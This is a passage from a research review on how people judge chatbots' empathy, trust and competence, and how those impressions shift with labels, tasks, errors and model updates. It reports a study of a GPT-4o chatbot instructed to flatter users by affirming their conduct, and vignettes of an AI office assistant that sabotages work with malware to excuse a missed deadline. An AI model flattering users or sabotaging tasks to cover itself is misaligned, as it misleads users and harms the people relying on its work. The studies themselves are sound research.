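| GPT-3 is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| GPT-3 gave effective advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| ELIZA is trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| ELIZA is empathetic | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| ELIZA gave effective advice | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |

For GPT-3, the gap in trust between the "caring" and "manipulative" groups is large, with a *d* of about 0.8. For ELIZA, none of the differences is significant. People agreed strongly that ELIZA often made no sense, and the descriptions did not make up for that. The pattern fits affect control theory's prediction that a flattering label improves people's judgement of good output more than of bad output, although ELIZA's ratings were so low that a bad label could hardly have reduced them.

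People did not always believe the description they were given. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of the "caring" group believed it, but only 44% of the "manipulative" group did.

Everyone used the same program, but they got different replies. MIT News describes a feedback loop in which people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote more positively and got more positive replies, while suspicion had the opposite effect. For GPT-3, the evidence is better for the negative half of this loop. People who judged it manipulative wrote more negatively as the conversation went on, and its replies also became more negative. The messages of people who judged it caring did not become more positive. The analysis grouped people by what they concluded about the chatbot rather than by what they were told, so a conversation that was going badly may have caused the suspicion.

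### The same words from a person or an AI

Other researchers keep the wording fixed and change only its supposed author. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, varied the real and presumed sources of messages separately. AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but less so once they learned that a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that these two effects roughly cancelled out. With accurate labels, people felt equally heard by either source.

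Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found the same penalty in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as human or AI. They found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. Most of the difference came from replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings or caring about the person.

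In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical medical advice as more empathic (*d* = 0.27) and more reliable (*d* = 0.28) when its label named a human author than when it named an AI. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand. A general dislike of AI should have lowered that rating too, so the result is some evidence for typification. People may well think a machine can explain things clearly but can't care about the person it is advising. The lower reliability rating is harder to predict from the type "machine", since Kelly's trivia players expected an AI to be more accurate than a person.

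An AI label can also make people respond better to the same message. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, asked 600 Americans to imagine arriving late for work and played them a recording of a rude supervisor. Everyone then heard the same recorded message of support, described as coming from either a coworker or an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI worried less about being judged by their helper (*d* = 0.44) and felt less anxious (*d* = 0.57).

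In a later experiment, 499 people told a chatbot built on GPT-4o about a real unpleasant encounter. Half believed it was a trained support hotline worker. On a scale where 50 meant "as empathetic as I expected", the chatbot averaged 71.9 when people knew it was an AI and 65.5 when they thought it was human. This is compatible with the penalty that Rubin and colleagues found, because people had expected much less empathy from an AI, so its replies could exceed their expectations and still seem less empathic than the same replies from a person.

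In another experiment, with 294 people, the chatbot also seemed more effective under the AI label (*d* = 0.33). Raveendhran and Foulk attribute this to the chatbot exceeding people's expectations. It's also possible that some people in the "human" group suspected it was a chatbot and felt deceived. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, people who suspected that AI had helped with a reply labelled "human" found it less empathic, although a reply that felt cold could equally have prompted the suspicion.

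### What people judge by without a label

Online, people often have no reliable label. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people chat by text in teams of three, without telling them that some of their teammates were AI agents. The teams worked on a creative, ethical or analytical task. Afterwards, each person marked each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

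People labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates as AI, and 27.6% of the human ones. The usual measure of how well people tell two things apart is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Here *d*′ is about 0.12, where 0 means no ability to tell them apart, and the difference from 0 was not statistically significant.

In teams with two people and one AI, a statistical model did much better than people, picking out the AI 95% of the time from features of the text such as its more varied vocabulary and lower share of function words, such as "the" and "of". When people explained why they thought a teammate was an AI, they instead mentioned quick replies, repetition, scripted wording and disagreement. They were also less likely to suspect teammates who wrote conversationally, although the AI agents wrote more conversationally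 than the people did. Quick replies were also a poor clue, because across the whole sample, slower replies pointed slightly towards an AI.

Demeanour still affected trust. Agents designed to be supportive averaged 5.57 out of 7 for trust, while those designed to be contrarian averaged 4.87. Human teammates averaged 5.47, so people trusted a supportive AI about as much as a person. Judgements of who was human were also more closely associated with ratings of trust and humanness than with any feature of the text that distinguished people from AI. When people have to supply the label themselves, they may partly base it on the impression they have already formed.

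### Are people giving the answers they think researchers want?

People who have just watched a video about AI companions can guess what the researchers hope to find and may answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Chen and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, and the result held. The check is only partial, because participants trying to please the researchers could also apply the video's message to other capacities. The results for the machine video are better evidence against a demand effect. Its viewers could guess at least as easily that low ratings were expected, but they didn't lower their ratings, even though cognitive capacities were rated at about 4.5 and had plenty of room to fall.

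Demand effects are a more serious worry in the motives experiment, where the researchers told people that the chatbot was caring and then asked whether it was empathetic. The "caring" group agreed more than the others that the statement had influenced them (4.57 out of 7, against 3.61 in the "no motives" group). Demand effects are less of a worry when each person sees one reply with one label, because it is harder to guess what is being compared.

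Most of these experiments also measured impressions minutes after a description or a single conversation. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* notes the same limitation in the empathy studies, which used brief exchanges. A five-minute video may have little effect on someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year.

### From ratings to conduct

Even a sincere change of opinion may not affect what people do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, a form of sycophancy (flattering agreement). A banner stayed visible above the chat throughout.

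Telling people "This chatbot is AI, not human" made no detectable difference to any measure. A warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust slightly (*d* between 0.11 and 0.18) and also lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but people felt just as understood and cared for. The warning did not reliably make them feel less in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends, even when it added that such flattery harms relationships and well-being.

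Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change perceptions without reducing influence, but their data support a more cautious claim. With the warnings, people's belief that they were in the right fell by a *d* of 0.08 or 0.09, not far below the smaller effects on trust. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting, and the results can't rule out a reduction of that size. The effects on trust and on belief are both small, and there is little evidence that only one is real. The study also measured people's willingness to apologise, not whether they did.

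People's choices can even contradict their ratings. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports experiments in which people repeatedly chose whether to receive a reply from a deck labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI". The labels were accurate. People picked the human deck more often but rated the AI replies higher. They rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI ratings may be higher because those who often picked AI already liked it. Still, a label can evidently put people off a source whose replies they would have rated highly.

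### Which predictions survive

Identical messages left people feeling more or less heard, and more or less judged, depending on the supposed sender, which contradicts the claim that beliefs about the source hardly matter. The cue account works better when people have no label, as the trust in supportive teammates shows.

The learning account explains why the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no effect, since people using a chatbot learn nothing new from it. It also explains why a description of caring motives was not enough to make people judge ELIZA well. It less easily explains why the AI label affects some judgements and not others, unless people start with separate estimates of empathy, reliability and clarity.

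Typification predicts that selectivity, but it also implies that the machine and tool videos should have made models seem to have less of a mind. Its defenders can answer that most people already think of a language model as a machine or a tool. That is plausible, since people who had not seen the companion video rated emotional capacities close to the bottom of the scale, but it is an explanation after the fact. The prediction that types change behaviour has mixed support. The machine video made people warier of contradictions, but no video changed how much they relied on Theta overall. People who thought they were writing to a hotline worker used about as many distress words as those who knew they were writing to an AI.

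Ratings after every reply would distinguish the learning account from typification more clearly. The tenant and her neighbour could read the same twenty replies under different labels. Their opinions should converge steadily if they are learning from samples, but if they are relying on types, the gap should last until a reply makes one of them give up the type.

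## Whether judgements change with task and setting, and carry over between systems

A week after the wrong total, the tenant asks the same chatbot, late at night, whether she is going to lose her home. She may judge it differently than she did over the contract, for several reasons. Her expectations may have changed, because she now wants comfort as well as facts. The chatbot may respond differently, since models adapt to what users write. Or she may read the same words differently. "You will probably be fine" is reassuring about a parking fee but can sound careless about an eviction.

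Researchers use the word "context" for several things that bear on different accounts. If people expect different things from a chatbot in different settings (the task, relationship and surroundings of an exchange), that supports typification. If they react differently to the same words in different settings, that counts against the idea that a chatbot's manner triggers a fixed social response. But if the chatbot's output has changed, a different judgement may simply be accurate.

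### What people want from a chatbot

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, studied expectations by letting people change a chatbot's personality while they talked to it. Sixty people used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with sliders from 1 to 5 for eight traits that earlier researchers had proposed for GPT-3. These included decency, engagement, neuroticism, subservience and "serviceability" (roughly, helpfulness). In random order, each person discussed an overwhelming week before a deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a project team member who wasn't contributing much. They set all eight sliders at the start and could then change one after each of the six exchanges.

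People wanted some of the same traits in every task. Engagement, serviceability and decency were always among the four traits they most often picked as noticeable or relevant. Across the tasks, they changed engagement and decency least, and neuroticism, subservience and instability most.

Other wishes depended on the task. By the end of the nightmare conversation, 58% of people wanted a chatbot that was profound and engaging as well as helpful and decent. In the team conversation, 58% set only serviceability and decency high. People doing the same task also wanted different things. In the deadline task, 47% ended with a chatbot high in five traits, and 38% with one high only in serviceability.

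The researchers also sorted people by how they moved the sliders. Some kept their settings steady, some explored and often raised traits as they went, and some reacted to the replies by moving traits up and down. In the nightmare task, 63% were reactive. In the team task, 48% were steady and 33% explored. The results for the deadline task are unclear, because the paper first reports that 63% explored but later describes most people as steady.

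The sliders recorded the character people wanted rather than the character they perceived. A quarter of the participants noticed little change when they moved a slider. The tasks were also more alike than their names suggest. The researchers classed the deadline conversation as "informational", but its instructions asked people to talk through a stressful period. A request for facts alone, such as the tenant's sum, might have produced a sharper contrast.

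### What customers expect before the first answer

People can bring different expectations to the same chatbot even when they all want customer service. *How Do People Ascribe Humanness to Chatbots?* (Rapp, Boldi and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,060 conversations from one day in September 2019 between customers of the Italian telecom company TIM and its chatbot, Angie. Angie introduced itself as a virtual assistant and followed fixed flowcharts. Differences in how customers first stated their problems therefore mostly came from the customers themselves, so this study comes closer than the slider experiment to isolating expectations.

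Rapp and colleagues explain the differences with "scripts", people's ideas of how a familiar kind of event normally goes. Some customers wrote long, courteous messages and left their contact details, as if sending an email. Some vented about past failures, as if filling in a complaint form. Others typed hurried fragments full of abbreviations, as if chatting with an operator. Only a minority wrote the short, careful phrases that suit a program. The email writers seemed to expect Angie to follow a long story, while the hurried customers seemed to expect it to guess what they had left out.

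This is good evidence that a type guides how people behave, and it shows how expectations can change the output. Angie prompted customers to rephrase messages that were too long or complicated, so someone who wrote to it considerately, as if to a person, probably got a worse answer than someone who typed a command.

However, the researchers inferred these expectations from customers' wording and never asked them what they thought. They acknowledge that customers may write in a particular style only because it is the easiest way to make a request. Someone used to writing formal complaints may write one to a machine without imagining a human reader. A current chatbot could also follow the long emails that Angie could not, so the same expectation would now do less harm.

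### How people read evidence in an emergency

Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, varied an assistant's manner independently of the evidence it cited. They showed illustrated stories to 140 Americans, whose average age was 66. The stories were about Arthur, an older man who lives alone, and his voice assistant, Robin. Robin gave Arthur a routine reminder or an emergency alert, then explained why, citing either earlier conversations with him or current sensor readings. Each participant saw both situations and both kinds of evidence, but saw Robin in only one manner, which was agreeable, disagreeable, extraverted or reserved.

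For a given situation and kind of evidence, all four versions cited the same facts in the same synthetic voice. When sensors showed that the bin was full, the agreeable Robin said a reminder "might be helpful", while the disagreeable one told Arthur, "Take it out now."

People found the agreeable Robin more empathic, likeable and trustworthy than the disagreeable one, but not detectably more intelligent. Citing sensors raised perceived intelligence by 0.17 points out of five. It also raised trust and willingness to rely on Robin, but made no detectable difference to perceived empathy. A direct comparison confirmed that the kind of evidence affected perceived intelligence more than perceived empathy. People therefore seem to have judged Robin's warmth mainly by its manner and its competence mainly by the evidence it cited.

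The finding about manner and intelligence is less certain because 39% of the intelligence ratings were at the maximum, which left little room for agreeable wording to raise them. The study can rule out an effect of half a standard deviation, but not a smaller one.

The kind of evidence cited made no detectable difference to any rating for routine reminders, but in emergencies, citing sensors raised perceived intelligence by 0.26 points, trust by 0.25 and reliance by 0.36. This is sensible, since a current sensor reading is better evidence of a fire than last week's conversation. The effect of an agreeable manner did not differ detectably between reminders and emergencies. That fits the view that manner triggers much the same response in any setting, though people also had good reason to dislike rudeness in both situations.

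This experiment comes closest to showing that people read the same output differently in different settings, but it doesn't quite isolate the effect of setting. Mathur and colleagues kept the kind of evidence constant across situations, but the reminders and alerts concerned different events, so their wording differed too. Participants were also judging an assistant in somebody else's home, and they might care less about politeness if their own stove may be on.

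### Assistant or confidant

People's relationship with a chatbot is also part of the setting. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 103 users of Replika, a chatbot marketed as a companion. All of them used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. Participants ranked 16 possible roles for their chatbot, with 1 as the most important.

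| Average rank of role | ChatGPT users | Replika users |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Tool | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Adviser | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Therapist | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| Friend | 9.8 | 4.0 |

The rankings mostly match how the chatbots are marketed, but interviews with 15 users of each system showed that people also used both chatbots in other roles. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT about their feelings. Many became deeply attached to the chatbot while denying that it was a real person, which the researchers call "bounded personhood".

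Replika users rated their chatbot 5.7 out of 7 for having a mind, compared with 3.8 for ChatGPT. Emotional trust was also higher for Replika, at 5.7 compared with 4.0, but trust in the chatbot's performance was about 4.5 for both. As in the experiment with Robin, judgements of warmth and competence did not move together.

The survey can't show that the relationship caused any of this, because the people, the programs and the uses all differed. Replika users were nearly eight years older on average, had less education and were more inclined to anthropomorphise technology in general. Each person also rated only one chatbot, once. It would be more informative to ask the same person about ChatGPT after an hour of spreadsheet work and again after an hour of confiding in it.

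### The same design in different countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested an assumption designers often make, that a more humanlike chatbot earns more trust. They ran two studies using GPT-4o, with 3,500 people in total. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with it for about four minutes about everyday subjects, such as food. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated its human-likeness at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of this gap may come from differences between countries in how people use rating scales.

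Participants' own explanations differed from what questionnaires usually ask about. Three-quarters rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about consciousness, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned it when asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Participants talked instead about how well the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied.

In the second study, researchers varied a chatbot's design and sociability for 2,400 people in six countries. The humanlike design had a human name and picture, an informal style and a varying response speed. The sociable chatbot showed warmth and asked personal follow-up questions. The version with both features seemed 0.39 points more human, out of five, than the one with neither. People also sent it more messages, but they did not find it more competent or intelligent. In a game with real stakes,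 they entrusted the two versions with almost the same number of points out of 100. The results rule out all but a small average effect on trust.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that this average hides cultural differences. In Brazil, humanlike versions raised people's reported trust and their wish to use the chatbot again. In Japan, a version with humanlike design but low sociability reduced both. These findings need repeating, since the researchers made 108 comparisons (three humanlike versions against the plain one, on six outcomes in six countries), and chance alone would make about five of them significant at the usual threshold. They describe the country results as exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country, but they are more confident when they conclude that design choices can build trust in one country and undermine it in another.

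The study also doesn't isolate how people in different countries read the same output. The chatbot's instructions were the same everywhere, but it wrote in the local language about subjects that users chose. Its informal Japanese may have been less natural than its informal Portuguese.

### From one task to the next

Judgements can also carry over, which means that people use a judgement about one task or system for another rather than changing it with the setting. Biswas and colleagues measured carry-over between tasks in their experiment on how people revise beliefs. A simulated AI system helped 240 people check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. When people's final rating of the AI's accuracy in one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next task was 3 to 4 points higher.

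If the wrong sum lowers the tenant's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy from 80% to 60%, she should start a new task with an estimate 6 to 8 points lower than she otherwise would. That could affect whether she accepts the chatbot's answers, since people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on that decision.

In the trivia study by Kelly and colleagues, AI systems that were good at one topic tended to be good at others. Someone who knows nothing about a chatbot's travel advice can therefore reasonably give some weight to how well it handles grammar. Biswas and colleagues expected a rational user to start afresh with each task, which is too strict a standard. Carry-over does more harm when people are also slow to revise their opinions, as they were in that study. Two people who use the same chatbot for the same tasks in a different order may then hold different opinions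 of it for some time.

### From one AI to all AIs

People also carry judgements from one system to others. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested this with moral judgements. In its first study, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot, that did calculations, looked up information and wrote summaries. In one version, the assistant downloaded malicious software before an important deadline to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its coworkers' work, and many of them got scolded. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure.

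Readers then rated how likely the assistant was to do immoral things, such as disobeying orders by breaking the law. They also rated how likely it was to do good things and how much it deserved moral concern. Finally, they answered the same questions about chatbot or human assistants in general, depending on which story they had read.

The second study, with 684 people, used the same story, but the assistant now had a name, Ezal, which earlier testers had found neither very human nor very machinelike. The groups were also much broader ("AIs, in general" and "humans, in general"), and everyone rated both.

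| Average rating for immoral behaviour (1–7) | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| First study: the chatbot assistant | 2.63 | 4.53 |
| First study: the human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 |
| First study: chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| First study: human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| Second study: Ezal as an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 |
| Second study: Ezal as a human | 2.70 | 5.58 |
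| Second study: AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Second study: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, the sabotage damaged the reputation of both the AI and the human assistant, with no significant difference between them. In the second, an AI's sabotage damaged the reputation of AIs in general and made them seem less likely to do good and less deserving of moral concern. A human's sabotage did not significantly change opinions of humans in general.

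The researchers conclude that people judge AIs as a group more harshly than humans for the actions of one member. Opinions of AIs did shift more than opinions of humans, but they did not end up harsher. Even after reading about a malicious AI, people thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general (3.61 against 4.15).

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see less variety among AIs than among humans, just as psychologists have long found that people see less variety in groups they don't belong to. They also suggest that people have too little experience of AIs to hold settled moral opinions about them. The learning account would predict the same thing, because readers already know that some humans are dishonest, whereas a dishonest AI may be the first they have come across. The experiments didn't test either explanation. A comparison with an unfamiliar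 human group would help to distinguish both from a special attitude to AI.

They also report that people judged the individual chatbot culprit more harshly than the human one in the first study, but the human more harshly in the second. They suggest that this changed because a name made the AI seem more human, or because people have stricter expectations of chatbots than of an unspecified AI. But the averages they give for the first study contradict the result they report for it. The human's rating for immoral behaviour rose by 2.63 points after the sabotage, and the chatbot's by only 1.90. If those averages are right, people judged the human culprit more harshly in both studies.

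Participants in these studies only read about an assistant and did not use one. The story also gave the chatbot an oddly human motive, since few people would expect a program to want an excuse for missing a deadline. The researchers excluded 16% of participants from the first study and 21% from the second for incomplete answers or failed checks. More people than expected misremembered whether the assistant was a person or an AI. The remaining participants gave their ratings right after reading, so the effect may have faded within days. It might also be weaker in people who have used AI systems without trouble for years.

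Other experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond deliberate wrongdoing. Manoli and colleagues cite 13 experiments on mistakes in government welfare programmes, which Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung ran with more than 3,000 participants. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people became less willing to use unrelated algorithms after seeing one perform badly.

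Good opinions of one chatbot may also carry over to others. In the survey of ChatGPT and Replika users, people who thought their own chatbot deserved rights tended to think that AIs in general did. After adjusting for general attitudes to technology, the correlation was 0.78 for ChatGPT users and 0.71 for Replika users. But a survey taken at one time can't show which opinion came first, and people who already believed that AIs deserve rights would naturally include their own chatbot.

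People are sometimes right to carry a judgement over from one chatbot to another, because chatbots from different companies may run on the same model. If the tenant's bank uses the model that got her sum wrong, she has good reason to check the bank's figures too. She has less reason if the bank uses a different model, but still some, because models often share weaknesses. Companies rarely tell customers which model they are talking to, so she can't easily know how much of her judgement to carry over.

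## What makes people revise an impression

A reputation for meaning well is easier to lose than one for competence. In general, people give bad acts more weight than good ones when judging morals, but successes more weight than failures when judging ability. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer explained both patterns by what people think each kind of person can do. People assume that a dishonest person can behave honestly but an honest person seldom steals, and that a strong chess player can lose but a weak one hardly ever beats a master.

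In the 1980s John Skowronski and Donal Carlston developed a general account in which people give most weight to whatever best separates one kind of person from another. For example, suppose a dishonest cashier steals on 20% of days and an honest one on 1%. Starting from even odds, one theft makes it 95% likely that the cashier is dishonest, while one day without a theft makes it only 55% likely that he is honest. Similarly, if a strong chess player beats a master 30% of the time and a weak one 1%, a win makes it 97% likely that the player is strong, while a loss makes it only 59% likely that he is weak.

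People forgive an able person's failure because anyone can be tired, bored or careless. They may not do the same for a chatbot, partly because chatbots make unfamiliar mistakes and partly because these excuses don't fit a program. A user who gets a wrong total may therefore take it as a fair sample of what the chatbot can do.

### Do errors weigh more for AI?

A proper test would compare good and bad acts of equal strength, by people and by AI systems, including acts that reflect on morals and acts that reflect on ability. Experiments so far have covered only parts of this comparison.

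One bad act does a lot of damage to people's impression of an assistant's morals. In experiments by Manoli and colleagues, readers expected less good behaviour from an assistant after it committed sabotage, and felt less moral concern for it. Both drops were larger when the saboteur was human than when it was an AI. But the experiments compared the saboteur with an assistant that did nothing remarkable, so they can't show whether an equally striking good deed would have changed opinions as much.

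When people judge a chatbot's ability, errors often seem to matter more than successes. Survey respondents in the study by Vafa and colleagues changed their beliefs more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on an AI adviser from the first conversations, which left little room for good advice to increase their trust. When reliance changed, it mainly fell, after people saw that the advice was wrong. Successes still had some effect. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and being right every time rather than half the time helped the models more than it helped the humans.

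Li and Steyvers (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's guess about which colour had more dots, along with its stated confidence. People judged whether the guess was right and got immediate feedback. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time. Depending on the group, its confidence was well matched to its accuracy, too high, too low, or reversed (high confidence signalled a mistake).

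In the first three groups, people's judgements were right 55% to 62% of the time in the first ten trials and 86% to 88% in the last ten. Li and Steyvers fitted a learning rule in which trust changes after each trial by

*α* × (*g* − *v*)

where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *v* is the probability the person had given to its being right, and *α* is a learning rate. They allowed *α* to differ between the AI's successes and its failures. Neither always had the higher rate. People learned most from whichever outcome was more informative about how to read the AI's confidence, much as Skowronski and Carlston would predict.

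This flexibility was limited in the reversed group, where accuracy rose from 42% to 69% but 44% of people never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, the people who failed were mostly ignoring the AI's confidence. They had stopped believing that a confident AI is usually right, but had not accepted that it was usually wrong. Similarly, the tenant could learn to disregard her chatbot's confident tone long before she treated it as a warning.

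### One small update

Biswas and colleagues' experiment on carry-over between tasks also measured how people revised their beliefs after each answer. The 240 participants did ten trials on each of three tasks. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. In each trial, people chose whether to use the AI's answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Before each task, they had also said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one.

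Those hypothetical answers make it possible to compare people with their own stated standards. Suppose the tenant thinks her chatbot has a 70% chance of getting the next question right. She says she would raise this to 73% after a right answer and lower it to 63% after a wrong one. She is reasoning as if she had already seen nine answers, 70% of them right. After *s* right answers in *t* new ones, her estimate should be

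(9 × 0.7 + *s*) / (9 + *t*)

After one error, her estimate is 6.3/10, or 63%, and after a second it is 6.3/11, or 57%. The first error lowers her estimate by 7 points, while a right answer would have raised it by 3. The error has a larger effect because she already expected the chatbot to be right, which makes an error more surprising, and not because she is biased against it.

The finding that people revise their beliefs about an AI about half as much as they should comes from comparing their revisions with this kind of calculation. At that rate, the tenant's estimate would fall to between 66% and 67% after the first error. But hardly anyone may revise by the average amount. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change. When estimates did change, they moved about 95% as far as the calculation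 implied. The tenant would most likely still say 70%, and otherwise might drop almost to 63%.

The 95% figure partly reflects how the researchers selected the data, since excluding every case of no movement makes the remaining movements look larger. People may also change their minds slightly without moving the slider, for example when their confidence slips from 70% to 68%. Still, the people who never moved it in 30 trials ended up worse informed. Their estimates were about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy at both the start and the end, while everyone else's error fell from about 31 points to 21.

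People revised their estimates more often when the outcome surprised them more. After allowing for surprise, they were still slightly more likely to revise after the AI's errors than after its successes. This is the opposite of how people judge human ability, where successes count for more than errors. But the difference is small, and people whose estimates were already near the top of the scale had little room to raise them. Relying on the AI made little difference, as people revised their estimates in 30% of the trials in which they had used its answer and 33% of those in which they had given their own.

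People's prior beliefs mattered at least as much as a single error. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation began each task with estimates about 8 points higher. That difference is larger than the amount the tenant's estimate would fall if the tenant took the wrong sum fully into account.

### Which errors change use

People also respond weakly to errors when money is at stake. In the preregistered diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who had seen five errors in ten attempts bid only 6 cents less for the tool than people who had seen one error. With a 50-cent reward, someone who took those error rates at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids were far below 45 cents even after one error. Participants had to write their own instructions for the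 new diagrams, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

Errors on easy diagrams had no clear extra effect on bids compared with errors on hard ones, but they had a slightly larger effect on what people said about AI in general, such as whether it made them more productive. The difference was only 0.09 points and came from an extra analysis, so it is weak evidence that silly mistakes harm an AI's reputation more than they reduce its use. If so, the tenant might laugh with her neighbour about the wrong sum but keep asking the chatbot about her lease.

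### Credit for one's own choices

People may also revise an impression because of their own actions. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) analysed a game in which a simulated robot scouted 24 dangerous places and advised the player whether to put on protective gear. Players died in the game if they entered a dangerous place without the gear. A script determined in advance when the robot would be right or wrong, so players with the same version of the robot got different results only because they made different choices.

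Players who made more correct choices rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity. Among 199 players, a player who made every choice correctly rated its benevolence about 0.75 points higher, out of seven, than one who got three-quarters right, after controlling for the robot's version and how often players followed its advice. The gap for integrity was about 0.5 points. The benevolence questions included whether the robot was concerned about the player's welfare, which has nothing to do with how well the player chose. Ratings of the robot's ability showed no such pattern, but only 78 people completed them.

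Gurney and colleagues interpret this as a form of the fundamental attribution error, in which people credit or blame the robot's character for the results of their own decisions. Liking the robot could also have improved players' decisions. They rated it after each of three missions, and those who liked it early may have read its explanations more carefully. If the researchers are right, though, the tenant could ignore a bad tip from the chatbot, get her deposit back, and think better of the chatbot as a result.

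### When the system itself changes

People can also revise their impression because a company changes the system, sometimes overnight. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. The app's maker then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

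De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, explain users' distress after the update as a reaction to "identity discontinuity". Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral traits and personality than by memories. On this explanation, a companion that turns cold can seem like a stranger even if it remembers everything. The active users they surveyed felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend, but the researchers recruited them from Reddit forums about the app, where devoted users gather.

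A second case came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to Boles (2026) in *Chatbot attachment issues*, the new model was reportedly colder and less sycophantic. Boles also reports that De Freitas's team compared reactions to the two updates by classifying 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each one.

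| | Replika, 2023 | ChatGPT, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas's team attributes the larger shift at Replika to the app's focus on intimate relationships. Another possible reason is that OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change came without warning. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive AI conversation reduced their sense of loss, especially among those who were strongly attached.

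Negative posts are also a rough measure of changed impressions, because some people were complaining about a product rather than mourning a character. The day after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the software that chose which version of the model answered had failed for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Someone who disliked GPT-5 on launch day could have been reacting to its personality, the fault, or both.

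Users sometimes report a change in a chatbot's character when no new model has appeared. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found that about 22% of the community's discussions of models were about personality drift within a supposedly stable version. Some of these users may be right, since companies do adjust products without renaming them. Others may have caused the change themselves, because chatbots become more like their users.

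Chance alone would also lead some users to report that a chatbot has gotten worse. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of requests and never changes. In any 20 requests, a user has about a 13% chance of seeing at least four failures, twice the average number. Among a million users who each make 20 requests, about 130,000 would see that many failures, and a few thousand complaints could fill a forum. A complaint by itself is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot has declined, even if the user is honest and careful.

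### The complaints about Claude

In August 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude had become worse. Some suspected the company of quietly weakening the model to save computing power. That September, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load, but confirmed that three separate faults had damaged some of Claude's answers.

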